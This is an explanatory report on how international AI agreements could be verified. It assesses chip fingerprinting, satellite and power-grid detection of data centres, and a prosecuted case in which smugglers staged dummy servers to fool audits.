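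The system depends on an accurate recording of the permitted work. If inspectors forget to record some permitted activity, the alarm goes off almost constantly, so they notice the mistake. But if the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the system can accept training as normal. In one of Kimpson's tests, adding 90 seconds of training to 28 minutes of calibration recordings was enough to hide one type of disguised training completely, and the permitted work set off fewer alarms than before. Testing the system with undisguised training would not have exposed the problem, because it still caught more than 99 per cent of that. Inspectors would therefore need to control what the chip runs while they make the recording, which requires much more access than clamping a probe around a cable.

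## Whether one AI chip can be told from another

AI chips do have individual physical signatures. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) ran the same short program on 24 Nvidia H200s and could tell from the results which chip had produced them. The differences arise during manufacturing, and the owner cannot switch them off. In practice, though, they can be measured only while the chip is running, either by running a program on it or by holding a probe next to it. The measurement is also useless without an earlier one of the same chip to compare it with.

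### Why identical designs produce different chips

The smallest parts of a modern transistor are only a few dozen atoms across, and no factory can place every atom identically. One transistor ends up slightly wider than its neighbour, or contains a few more of the boron atoms that control how it conducts. These differences affect a chip's timing, because some transistors switch sooner than others, and its leakage, the small current that passes through a transistor even when it is off. They also affect the switching currents and the radio waves those currents produce. Cobb, Temple and colleagues (2013) explain in a patent application for the US Air Force, *Intrinsic Physical Layer Authentication of Integrated Circuits*, that even chips cut from one silicon wafer differ in these ways. A chip works normally as long as the differences stay within tolerance.

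For *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal* (2022), Sinha, Guliani and colleagues tested more than 90 per cent of the graphics processors (GPUs) in five American research clusters, the largest of which had 27,648 Nvidia V100s. All the GPUs in a cluster were the same model, but the time they took to multiply two large matrices varied by 7 to 9 per cent, excluding a few chips that took up to one and a half times as long as the median. Sinha and colleagues attribute the variation to manufacturing differences combined with power management. A V100 has to stay within 300 watts, so a chip that leaks more current has less power left for computing and runs at a lower clock speed. *Methodology for GPU Frequency Switching Latency Measurement* (2025) reports that four A100s in one server also differed in how long they took to change clock speed.

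Speed alone would not identify a chip. If an inspector could measure the calculation time to within 0.1 per cent, a range of 8 per cent would contain about 80 distinguishable values. In a cluster of 27,648 chips, about 350 would share each value. A device fingerprint therefore combines many small differences. Ten independent measurements with 80 possible values each would allow 80¹⁰ combinations, or about 10¹⁹, although measurements on one chip are rarely independent.

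### Radio fingerprints at close range

In an early test, Cobb, Laspe and colleagues (2012) recorded the radio emissions of 40 nearly identical devices, and their software identified the right device more than 99.5 per cent of the time. When software compares two recordings, a stricter threshold for calling them a match rejects more genuine matches but accepts fewer false ones. At the threshold where these two error rates were equal, each was below 0.05 per cent, a figure known as the equal error rate.

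In the procedure described in the patent application, the chip executes a known series of instructions while a sensor records its emissions. Software then divides the recording into short regions and calculates statistics for each, such as the variance of the signal's strength. The instructions must be known because emissions depend on the program as well as the chip. In their survey of electromagnetic side channels, Sayakkara, Le-Khac and Scanlon (2019) show that a small circuit board emitted completely different patterns when it ran two programs that blinked a light in different ways.

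In one of the patent's examples, the sensor is built into a smart-card reader, within centimetres of the chip. Most later work stays at that range. *To See or Not to See* (2025), a survey of device fingerprinting, notes that many electromagnetic methods use a near-field probe and that researchers typically test them on tens of devices. One study tested only five devices of the same type. The survey adds that existing systems often don't account for other devices nearby or for an owner who tries to deceive them.

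A server with eight AI chips would be a much harder case, and no published study appears to have tried to identify individual AI chips by their radio signals. Zhan and colleagues separated the signals of two similar desktop cards, but recognising one chip among millions is far harder.

### Circuits designed to expose the variation

A physical unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit that takes an input, called the challenge, and returns a response that depends on manufacturing differences between chips. In one classic design, a signal travels along two nominally identical paths, and a circuit at the end records which copy arrives first. The challenge sets switches that determine the paths, so 64 switches allow 2⁶⁴ different pairs of paths. The function is called unclonable because a manufacturer has no practical way to build a second chip that gives the same responses.

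Ordinary memory can also serve as a PUF. SRAM, the fast memory inside a processor, is made of cells that each settle at 0 or 1 when the power comes on. If manufacturing left the two halves of a cell slightly unequal, that cell nearly always settles the same way. In *Investigating SRAM PUFs in large CPUs and GPUs*, Van Aubel, Bernstein and Niederhagen (2015) looked for such start-up patterns in existing products. They found usable ones in the GTX 295, an old Nvidia gaming card, but none in a newer GPU or an AMD processor. According to AMD's manuals, such processors clear their registers during start-up, before any software can read them.

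A memory pattern is also easy to copy. According to *Using Preformed Resistive Random Access Memory to Create a Strong Physically Unclonable Function* (2025), all of an SRAM PUF's responses fit in memory, and an attacker who controls the challenges may be able to map every response. The owner of an AI chip could then record the pattern once and have another machine send it. An inspector needs a fingerprint with so many possible challenges that the owner cannot record every response in advance.

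### Timing fingerprints of ordinary GPUs

A chip can be fingerprinted without a special circuit. *DRAWNAPART* (Laor, Mehanna and colleagues, 2022) showed that a web page can fingerprint a visitor's GPU. A GPU has many execution units that work in parallel. The page has the GPU draw a set of points, one of which takes much longer to calculate than the others, so the total time depends almost entirely on the unit that handles that point. The page repeats this with a different point or combination of points made slow each time, and the list of times is the fingerprint. Recording it takes around two seconds.

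In the laboratory, Laor and colleagues tested 88 devices in nine groups. The table shows the best result for five of the groups.

| Graphics processor | Devices | Correctly identified | By guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel HD Graphics 2500 | 10 | 93.0% | 10.0% |
| Intel HD Graphics 4600 | 23 | 63.7% | 4.3% |
| Nvidia GTX 1650 | 10 | 95.8% | 10.0% |
| Apple M1 | 4 | 73.1% | 25.0% |
| Mali-G77 (Samsung Galaxy S20 phones) | 6 | 92.7% | 16.7% |

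The researchers also checked that the fingerprint came from the chip. When they swapped the hard drives of two computers, the software still recognised each computer correctly. When they swapped the processors, which contained the GPUs, the fingerprints moved with the processors.

The results were much weaker outside the laboratory. Laor and colleagues collected fingerprints from 2,550 volunteers' devices over seven months. In one test, the software had ten earlier sessions from each of roughly 2,000 devices and had to identify which device produced a later session. It succeeded 9.2 per cent of the time, compared with 0.05 per cent for guessing. That accuracy is useful to an advertiser who combines the fingerprint with other clues, but an inspector could not treat a match as proof of identity.

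Newer methods make the units compete directly. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in WebGPU through Hardware-based Device Fingerprinting* (Hohentanner, Kemmerzell and Florschütz, 2025) identified the right device out of 500 with 70 per cent accuracy. *CPU-Auth* (2026) applies a similar idea to ordinary processors by timing their changes in clock speed.

### Timing fingerprints of data-centre GPUs

Tee and Happel adapted the method of Hohentanner and colleagues for the H200. Every processing unit on the chip tries to add one to a shared counter and records the number it finds there. Units that reach the counter earlier record lower numbers, and the order differs from chip to chip. The inspector chooses a number, called a seed, that determines the program's delays and which part of each unit participates. A new seed produces a new fingerprint, so an owner cannot simply replay an old one.

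The experiment used 24 rented H200s and ran the program ten times per seed on each chip, with two seeds. Each run took about 2.9 seconds. Eight of each ten runs served as the record and the other two as the test. A single test run identified the right chip 98.8 per cent of the time. Using the better match of two runs raised this to 100 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval whose lower bound was 98.5 per cent.

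This is the strongest published evidence for AI chips, but the task was easier than an inspector's. Every chip tested was already in the record, so the software only had to choose the closest of 24 and never had to identify a chip as missing from the record. Twenty-four chips also form only 276 pairs. Even if none of those pairs matched falsely, the true rate of false matches could still be about 1 per cent, treating the pairs as independent. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take a much larger sample.

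Alpay and Başaran (2026), in *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40*, fingerprinted another data-centre GPU by timing its memory. They measured how long each of the L40's 142 processing units took to fetch data from a cache that all the units share. The times ranged from 222 to 339 clock cycles, depending on where the unit and the data were. Two L40s had almost the same average time, 277.5 and 277.8 cycles, but the pattern of times across the units differed enough for software to tell the two chips apart every time.

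Alpay and Başaran think that the patterns differ because of manufacturing variation and because the full design has 144 units, two of which Nvidia disables in each L40. There are 10,296 ways to choose two of 144 units, so the disabled units alone could not distinguish every L40. A test on two chips also cannot show how often two L40s would look alike.

### Recognising the model is a different task

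Some methods identify only a chip's model, while others identify the model first and then the individual chip. *EM-ID: Tag-less Identification of Electrical Devices via Electromagnetic Emissions*, from Disney Research, describes a low-cost reader that first recognises a device as, for example, an iPhone 6 and then compares it with every iPhone 6 in a database. The journal version of *DRAWNAPART* adds a check on whether a computer has the GPU model it reports.

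Memory timing can also reveal a chip's model. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, found that the V100's memory behaves as a single block, while the H200's units fall into two groups of 66. The B200, which has two pieces of silicon in one package, has two groups of 74, and fetching data from the other piece takes 30 cycles longer. These patterns follow from the design, so every H200 should show the same division.

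Zhang, Foerster and colleagues (2024), in *Hardware and Software Platform Inference*, identified GPU models from the numerical outputs of AI models running on them. Computers round their results as they go along, and different GPUs add up numbers in different orders. An example that rounds to whole numbers shows why the order matters:

(100.4 + 0.4) + 0.5 → 101 + 0.5 → 102

100.4 + (0.4 + 0.5) → 100.4 + 1 → 101

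Real chips keep many more digits, so the difference shows up only in the last digits of the probabilities a language model assigns to possible next words.

In their main test, Zhang and colleagues sent 256 requests to a model they knew. Their program had to choose among 18 combinations of three GPU models, two number formats and three ways of programming one step of the calculation. It was right 83.9 per cent of the time, compared with 5.6 per cent for guessing. With software that companies use to serve AI models, the program was right 99.1 per cent of the time across 16 combinations of two GPUs and various settings.

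The method works poorly on AI models it was not trained on. In tests on such language models, it correctly identified which of four number formats was in use only 23 to 60 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. It could not distinguish an RTX 8000 from an RTX 2080 Ti, because both calculate the same way. An operator could also disguise the hardware by adding small random errors to the outputs.

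Other work on rounding confirms that it does not identify individual chips. *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (2024) lists rounding fingerprints for many GPUs. The H100 NVL's fingerprint was different with an older set of software. The A40, a data-centre card, had the same fingerprint as the RTX 3080 and 3090 gaming cards. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) proposes using rounding differences to confirm the GPU model, but states that they do not distinguish individual GPUs. Two working H100s with the same software and settings follow the same steps, so they round in the same way.

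### Why a chip needs enrolment and an isotope does not

All plutonium-239 emits the same gamma-ray energies, so an inspector with a published table can recognise plutonium that nobody has measured before. Which units of an H200 are slow varies from chip to chip, so no published table can list them. Someone has to measure each chip in advance and store the result with its serial number, a step called enrolment. This variation also makes individual chips easier to tell apart than drums of plutonium from one batch, because identical nuclei give almost identical readings.

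Tee and Happel propose enrolling chips before they are sold. Each seed should be used only once, so monthly checks over five years would need 60 of them. With eight runs per seed, enrolment would take

60 × 8 × 2.9 seconds = 1,392 seconds

or about 23 minutes per chip. A factory could probably fit that into its normal testing. Daily checks would raise the figure to almost 12 hours per chip. Chips that are already in use present a bigger problem, because inspectors would have to enrol them on site and could enrol only those that the owner showed them.

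### One measurement against 20.2 million records

Suppose that inspectors had managed to enrol all 20.2 million frontier AI chips in Koopmanschap and Barten's count. They now measure a chip whose identity they do not know and compare the result with every record. If two different chips match falsely once in 10,000 comparisons, the expected number of wrong candidates is

20,200,000 × 1/10,000 = 2,020

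The right record is probably among the matches, but the measurement cannot distinguish it from about 2,020 wrong ones. At a false-match rate of 0.05 per cent, the upper limit that Cobb and colleagues reported for 40 devices, there would be about 10,000 wrong matches. To expect fewer than one, the rate would have to be below 1 in 20.2 million.

A smuggled chip that nobody had enrolled would also falsely match about 2,020 enrolled chips. If the fingerprint were good enough, the chip would match no enrolled chip, and inspectors would know at once that it had not been enrolled.

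Identification is easier when the owner states which chip it is, because the inspector then needs only one comparison. A substitute would pass once in 10,000 attempts, so a fingerprint that is useless for searching the whole register can still be good for checking a serial number.

More measurements also help. If the errors were independent, a second one with a different seed would leave 2,020 / 10,000, or about 0.2, wrong candidates. But two chips that look alike under one seed may also look alike under the next, especially if they have the same disabled units. The published samples are far too small to show whether they do.

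### Drift with temperature, software and age

A fingerprint also has to stay recognisable for as long as the chip is in use. Short tests are encouraging. Alpay and Alpay kept an RTX 5090 at full load for six hours, and its memory timing typically varied by only 0.09 clock cycles. Laor and colleagues saw no effect from temperature between 26.4 and 37 degrees Celsius. But the range in a data centre can be wider, and in the air-cooled clusters that Sinha and colleagues studied, GPU temperatures differed by 30 degrees or more.

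Workload can change the finer details of a chip's fingerprint even when the chip is stable. Alpay and Başaran trained software to recognise the individual processing units inside an idle L40. Under full load, the software's accuracy fell to 8.5 per cent, although the average time for each unit had hardly changed. Training on measurements from a busy chip brought accuracy back up to 91.4 per cent. The test covered only identifying units within one chip, not telling chips apart.

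Restarts and updates made identification harder. After Laor and colleagues rebooted a group of computers, their software identified only 50.3 per cent correctly. Some computers kept the same fingerprint, while others produced a new one at every restart. A new version of the Chrome browser lowered accuracy from about 90 per cent to about 60 per cent, until the researchers trained the software on both versions. An AI chip has drivers and firmware (its built-in software) instead of a browser, and its owner normally decides when to update them.

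Transistors also slow down as they age, at different rates. No published study appears to have tracked the fingerprints of AI chips for years, and Tee and Happel list ageing, transport, restarts and temperature among the factors that still need testing.

Plutonium changes with age too, as its plutonium-241 turns into americium, but physicists can calculate how fast. Nobody can predict the ageing of an individual chip that precisely. Inspectors would have to accept looser matches, which means more false matches, or renew the records from time to time. If a record has become too old to match reliably, the owner could present a different chip when it is renewed.

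### Distance and cooperation

| Evidence | What it identifies | Tested on | Where the measurement happens | What the owner has to allow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio emissions (Cobb and colleagues) | The individual | 40 devices | Beside the chip | A sensor and a known program |
| Drawing times (Laor and colleagues) | The individual, unreliably | 88 devices in the laboratory, 2,550 outside | On the chip | A program in the browser |
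| Race for a counter (Tee and Happel) | The individual | 24 H200s | On the chip | A program on the chip |
| Memory timing (Alpay and Başaran) | The individual | Two L40s | On the chip | A program on the chip |
| Rounding (Zhang and colleagues) | The model | Several GPU models | Anywhere with an internet connection | Requests to a known AI model, with unaltered outputs |

A timing program can send its result over the internet, so an inspector could check a chip from another continent, far beyond the range of any neutron detector. But the owner has to run the program, and Alpay and Alpay acknowledge that whoever controls the machine can cut the power or refuse to run their test. Inspectors will notice a refusal and can demand an explanation if the chip is on a register, but they can't send the program to a chip they don't know exists.

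## Heat and power use at the data centre

To find undeclared AI chips, an inspector has to look for the places where they run. Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, and the chip would soon shut down or fail if nothing carried that heat away. Ten thousand chips therefore need a power supply and a cooling plant large enough for a satellite to photograph. The chips produce heat only while they are running, but the cooling equipment stays in place when they are off.

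### From the chip to the cooling plant

With its share of the server's other parts, an H100 accounts for 1.275 kilowatts, an eighth of the server's rated 10.2. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the organisation catalogues large AI data centres, adds 14 per cent for other computing equipment and then 20 to 40 per cent for cooling and other overheads. For 10,000 H100s at their rated power, the lower figure gives

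10,000 × 1.275 kW × 1.14 × 1.2 ≈ 17 megawatts

and the higher one gives about 20. Servers usually run below their rated power, and Koopmanschap and Barten use a round 10 megawatts for the same number of chips.

They add that such a facility fits into roughly 2,000 square metres. Ten megawatts over that area is 5 kilowatts per square metre, about five times the power of full sunlight. The walls and roof cannot shed heat that fast, so pumps and fans have to move it outdoors. Commonly, air or liquid carries the heat from the chips to a water circuit. A chiller, which works like a large refrigerator, cools the water and passes the heat to the outside air or to a cooling tower, where evaporating water carries it away.

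This equipment gives a rough measure of the computing inside. Epoch AI estimates the power of the computing equipment (IT power) as

IT power = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. Analysts estimate a cooling unit's capacity from features such as the number and diameter of its fans, using the specifications of hundreds of products. At one building of Google's data centre in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Their model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, close to the figure of about 212 megawatts calculated from the water flow stated in a permit.

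Where Epoch AI had only another estimate to compare with, its model's results were between 77 and 118 per cent of that estimate, although the analysts had tuned the model partly on the same data. Misidentifying equipment causes larger errors. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

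### What a satellite can see

Epoch AI's analysts look around a large building for cooling units with fans on top, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Warehouses and factories may have one of these but seldom all three. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* explains that images with 50-centimetre pixels are sharp enough to show most of these features, but the small fans on air-cooled chillers usually require pixels smaller than 30 centimetres.

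Such images can contradict an owner's account. In April 2025, the developer of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures were complete. An image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, although the developer may have meant something else by "steel structures". At xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis, photographs taken from an aeroplane showed 35 gas turbines, but the permits covered only 15. Estimates of Colossus's capacity based on its cooling equipment ranged from about 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published capacity of 300 megawatts.

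In both cases, the analysts already knew where to look. The Federation of American Scientists considers visible-light images poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch, because even very large ones can look too generic. Epoch AI usually starts with news, company announcements and permits, then turns to images. Cooling fans are the most useful feature to look for, but the standard Amazon data centre has no obvious ones outside, even though it can house tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch AI expects that design to become less practical as chips produce more heat in less space.

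Thermal images can also help show whether a site is running. A thermal camera measures infrared radiation from warm surfaces, such as a roof or a chiller's casing, and works at night. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* advertises thermal imaging as a way for investors to learn when a data centre goes live. The company's second thermal satellite, launched in March 2026, takes images with 3.5-metre pixels. These images can distinguish a hot cooling plant from the roof beside it, but they cannot show what produced the heat. According to DataCentreNews UK, SatVu plans to use the same approach to monitor blast furnaces and cement kilns.

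### Ten thousand chips, a thousand and a hundred

Koopmanschap and Barten examined how these signs fade as a facility gets smaller.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling equipment | Where else it is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very large commercial buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on the roof or beside the building | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and mid-size offices |
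| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 43 per cent of commercial buildings in the United States |

The largest clusters stand out because their cooling equipment is large for the building. Cooling towers serve 43 per cent of American commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres but only 3 per cent of smaller ones, so an array of them beside a 2,000-square-metre building is unusual. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the chillers look like those of a hospital. A hundred H100-equivalents fit in a 12-metre container with no distinctive exterior. The MIRI draft treaty would let at most two H100 servers go unregistered, and these draw about a fifth as much power as that container.

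The boundary at 10,000 H100-equivalents depends on power use, and newer chips do more computing per megawatt. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the Omaha site has 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 megawatts of IT power, or about 840 H100-equivalents per megawatt. It projects 904,000 H100-equivalents and 395 megawatts for the third quarter of 2028, or about 2,290 per megawatt. At that rate, 10,000 H100-equivalents would need 4.4 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten state that large cooling towers and chiller plants are economic only above 5 to 10 megawatts, so a cluster of that size could lose its most conspicuous feature within two years.

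The experimental support for the boundary comes from one program for recognising data centres in satellite images, which Joshua Clymer published in 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four of the smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts). With only four small data centres in the sample, a program that could find half of all such data centres would still miss all four one time in 16. The sample also had no data centre between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the real boundary could lie anywhere in that range.

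Koopmanschap and Barten give no false-alarm rate for the program, though a search of a whole country would depend on it. If the country had a million buildings to check and the program wrongly flagged one in a thousand, analysts would have to investigate 1,000 false alarms. The authors acknowledge that they rely on a single open study and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Their estimates also assume that nobody is hiding the facility. With deliberate concealment, they could not rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

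### Other users of large, steady loads

A power company can see a 10-megawatt customer in its records whatever the building looks like. Data centres draw nearly the same power day and night, while most offices and shops use much less at night. But smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and chip factories also run around the clock. Cryptocurrency mines resemble data centres even more closely, because they are also halls full of chips, with fans and a substation. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, with a combined capacity of about 10,300 megawatts and individual sites of up to 500 megawatts.

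Many data centres have little to do with AI. In a 2023 survey cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, Pilz and Heim estimated that there were between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Below 0.1 megawatts, candidate sites include ordinary businesses with refrigeration or telephone equipment, and the United States alone has millions of these businesses.

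Data centres also react to faults on the grid in a recognisable way. When the voltage dips, their protective equipment may switch them to batteries and then to generators, which suddenly removes a large load from the grid. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026) reports that about 3,800 megawatts dropped off in this way after a single line fault in Virginia on 22 July 2026. This reaction does not identify AI chips either, because 28 of the 32 such events of at least 100 megawatts in Texas since January 2023 involved cryptocurrency mines.

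### Power swings from synchronised training

Training draws power in a more distinctive pattern than a steady load. The chips in a training run calculate, exchange results and then begin the next step together. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) reports measurements showing repeated drops in power when a GPU is training a language model and irregular bursts when it is running a finished one.

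The drops reach the grid because they happen on thousands of chips at once. Suppose that each of 10,000 chips varies by 300 watts. If they vary independently, most of the changes cancel out, and the total typically varies by

300 W × √10,000 = 30 kilowatts

If they vary in step, the total changes by

300 W × 10,000 = 3 megawatts

which is a hundred times as much. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) cites measurements on large H100 training runs in which the swings repeated anywhere from once a second to once every few tens of seconds. Running finished models causes smaller swings because fewer servers work in step, according to *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026).

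Engineers have recorded the pattern from outside a data centre. In *When AI Data Center Dynamics Shift*, Mishra, Delaree and colleagues (2026) analysed grid measurements, taken 30 times a second, of a 100-megawatt AI training load served by Dominion Energy, a utility in Virginia. For long periods the current rose and fell 0.4 times a second, or once every 2.5 seconds. A second component repeated at twice that rate, as expected from a regular cycle that is not a smooth wave. Both components vanished one day in July. The pattern changed completely every few days, probably because the operator changed the training configuration, and some patterns later returned.

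In a three-hour recording from the same site, Mishra and colleagues' software marked the start and end of all five major bursts of faster activity, at up to seven cycles a second, with no false marks in the quiet periods. The software detected changes at a known site, which is much easier than recognising an unknown site as an AI data centre.

A regular 2.5-second cycle that lasts for days is a more specific sign than a steady 100 megawatts, since offices, cold stores and paper mills have no obvious reason to produce one. Even so, Cheerla and Yogarathnam recount that the 0.4-hertz cycle in Dominion's records was at first mistaken for a stability problem on the grid. AI data centres might also be confused with steel mills. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) quotes a Texas reliability official who compared the load of AI data centres to that of steel mills, with "very fast, very large ramps".

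Electric arc furnaces, which melt scrap steel, may be distinguishable from AI training because their power use varies erratically. In a second set of measurements, from a data centre that was not training AI, Mishra and colleagues attributed a period of activity across many frequencies to a nearby arc furnace. A faulty backup power system at the same data centre caused an oscillation of more than 14 cycles a second for over two hours. Weather models and other large scientific calculations also proceed in steps, so they could produce regular swings in power use. Nobody appears to have published a test of how reliably AI training can be distinguished from these other loads using grid measurements.

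The swings might help with clusters that operators spread over several sites, since chips that train one model together keep the same rhythm wherever they are. Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry*, proposed a method that uses the power readings utilities already collect about once a second. It calculates how much of the variation at several substations follows a single common pattern. If N substations vary equally and every pair has the same correlation ρ, the result is

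synchronisation index = (1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

The index is one third for three unrelated substations, 0.8 when their correlation is 0.7, and 1 when they are perfectly synchronised. The method also shows which substations contribute most. Chaudhary and colleagues tested it on a simulated grid with three AI data centres, so its performance on a real grid is unknown. Readings taken once a second would miss or distort cycles faster than one every two seconds.

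All these methods need data from the power company. A meter at the site boundary cannot always show why the load changed, because a drop in computing and a switch to backup power can look the same. Small clusters are even harder to recognise, since the load of a 1-megawatt site cannot change by more than 1 megawatt, and power use at nearby factories and offices may vary by more than that.

Utilities are also starting to limit these swings, which can damage the grid. Cheerla and Yogarathnam report that Southern Company, an American utility, caps a facility's swings at 10 megawatts for frequencies from 0.1 to 5 cycles a second and at 2.5 megawatts for faster ones. Operators of large sites will have to smooth their demand to comply, which will weaken the most specific signal a data centre sends into the grid.

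### Chips counted and chips located

When Koopmanschap and Barten used the catalogue of known sites, it covered only 15 per cent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips, although Epoch AI had traced most of the chips to an owner. The catalogue has since grown, and by 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that it covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity (90 per cent confidence interval: 30 to 79 per cent). The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because the first is a share of chips and the second is a share of computing capacity, which gives more weight to newer chips. Even at the top of the interval, about a fifth of the capacity would be at sites missing from the catalogue.

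Epoch AI lists Colossus 2 in Memphis as the largest known site in mid-2026, with about 1.5 million H100-equivalents and 1,246 megawatts. The missing capacity is probably in much smaller sites. Epoch AI acknowledges that the many data centres below 100 megawatts could add up to significant capacity.

Tracing a chip to an owner also does not establish where it is, because the buyer may have installed it in another country. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* uses sales figures, company statements and analysts' estimates to identify buyers. Its estimates for China leave out smuggled chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had not traced 4.5 million chips to a particular company, attributing 1.12 million of them to China as a whole and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. They expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted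 for.

### Tracking chips or watching buildings

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that inspectors should concentrate on chips rather than data centres, partly because the buildings are hard to find. Developers are learning to train one model across several distant sites, so clusters of 5,000 chips could matter. Such a cluster needs about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, which they consider too little to reveal its location. They also estimate that chips become about 1.6 times as energy-efficient each year. At that rate, the same computing capacity would need about 0.6 megawatts after five years.

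Scher and Thiergart also argue that an agreement on AI concerns chips, not buildings. AI used less than 20 per cent of data centre power in 2024, so inspectors who visited every large site would spend most of their time in places without AI chips. Some of those sites would hold classified government systems, which no state would willingly open. Finally, they cite the small number of chip factories.

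The main argument for satellites is that a state can photograph another's territory without permission, whereas tracking chips requires the cooperation of their makers and owners. A data centre also usually takes 18 to 30 months to go from concept to operation, according to the Federation of American Scientists, which gives satellites time to observe land clearing, foundations and cooling equipment as each appears. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* argues that the massive chillers at the largest sites are hard to hide.

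In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) treat satellite images as a less robust supplement to methods such as security features in chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and whistleblower programmes. Scher and Thiergart also conclude that an agreement would benefit from monitoring both chips and data centre construction. Their plan for chips already in use starts with owners' declarations and inspections of the declared sites. If an owner leaves 1,000 chips out of the declaration, inspectors have no record to follow, and a satellite would show only a building with chillers like those of a mid-size office.

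## Serial numbers and labels: the dummy-server case

Even when a chip is on record, inspectors must confirm that it is where the owner says. A switched-off AI server in a closed box emits nothing they can use, so they usually compare the serial number on its label with the one on the invoice. This check can fail. In a criminal case in New York, for example, US prosecutors allege that smugglers put thousands of fake servers in a warehouse after sending the real ones to China.

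### What a serial number proves

The manufacturer puts a sticker with a serial number on each server and records the number with the buyer's name and the delivery address. An inspector can later read the sticker and look up the record. But if someone moves the sticker to an empty case, the inspector will find the same record.

Exporters also rely on indirect evidence before they ship. BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that enforces US export controls, advises chip exporters to be suspicious if the final recipient is a freight forwarder or a mail centre, or if its address resembles that of a company on a sanctions list. Officials also need accurate records of where chips went to enforce limits on quantity. For example, a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register caps licensed sales of a chip to China and Macau at half the number shipped to customers for use in the United States.

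### The scheme that prosecutors describe

The indictment charges three men associated with the server manufacturer Supermicro. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the company and sat on its board, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was a broker who worked for it as a contractor. In March 2026 the Department of Justice set out the allegations in *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*.

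Liaw and Chang allegedly had executives at a Southeast Asian company order servers as if for the company's own use. Supermicro assembled many of them in the United States and sent them to the buyer through its Taiwan facilities. A logistics firm then repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China. The buyer spent about $2.5 billion on servers between 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million worth went to China from late April to mid-May 2025.

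Both figures are in dollars, but the price of a server gives a rough estimate of how many servers they represent. The servers that Malaysian customs seized in October 2026 were worth about $400,000 each. At that price, and with eight chips per server, $510 million would buy about 1,250 servers (10,000 chips), and $2.5 billion would buy about 6,100 servers (49,000 chips).

Supermicro's compliance staff noticed that the buyer's orders were growing, put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Prosecutors say Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases, which suggested the buyer had enough data-centre space for its purchases. Running 6,100 servers at their rated power would take about 60 megawatts, so an auditor could have asked for electricity bills or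 checked satellite images of the supposed sites.

For a company audit in August 2025, the group allegedly filled a rented warehouse with thousands of non-working replicas of Supermicro servers. Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro launches internal probe after cofounder's arrest*, adds that the group organised an on-site team to set up the replicas and arranged the team's meals and van transport.

The group allegedly reused some of the replicas for a Commerce Department inspection that December. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker unpacking them, using a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers, and putting the replicas back into Supermicro boxes.

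It is less clear how closely anyone examined the replicas. According to KEYT, Sun allegedly took photos and videos of the staged servers for one of the auditors, who was "off-site enjoying entertainment paid for" by the buyer. That auditor may never have touched a replica. The Department of Justice says only that the staging was an attempt to pass the December inspection. The case is therefore stronger evidence that an audit can fail than that the replicas were convincing.

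### What Sun admitted and what Liaw denies

Sun first pleaded not guilty, then changed his plea on 8 October 2026. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that he pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the plea was part of a deal with prosecutors and that a judge will sentence him in September 2027. Both articles attribute the dummy-server allegations to the indictment rather than the plea, so it is unclear which details Sun admitted.

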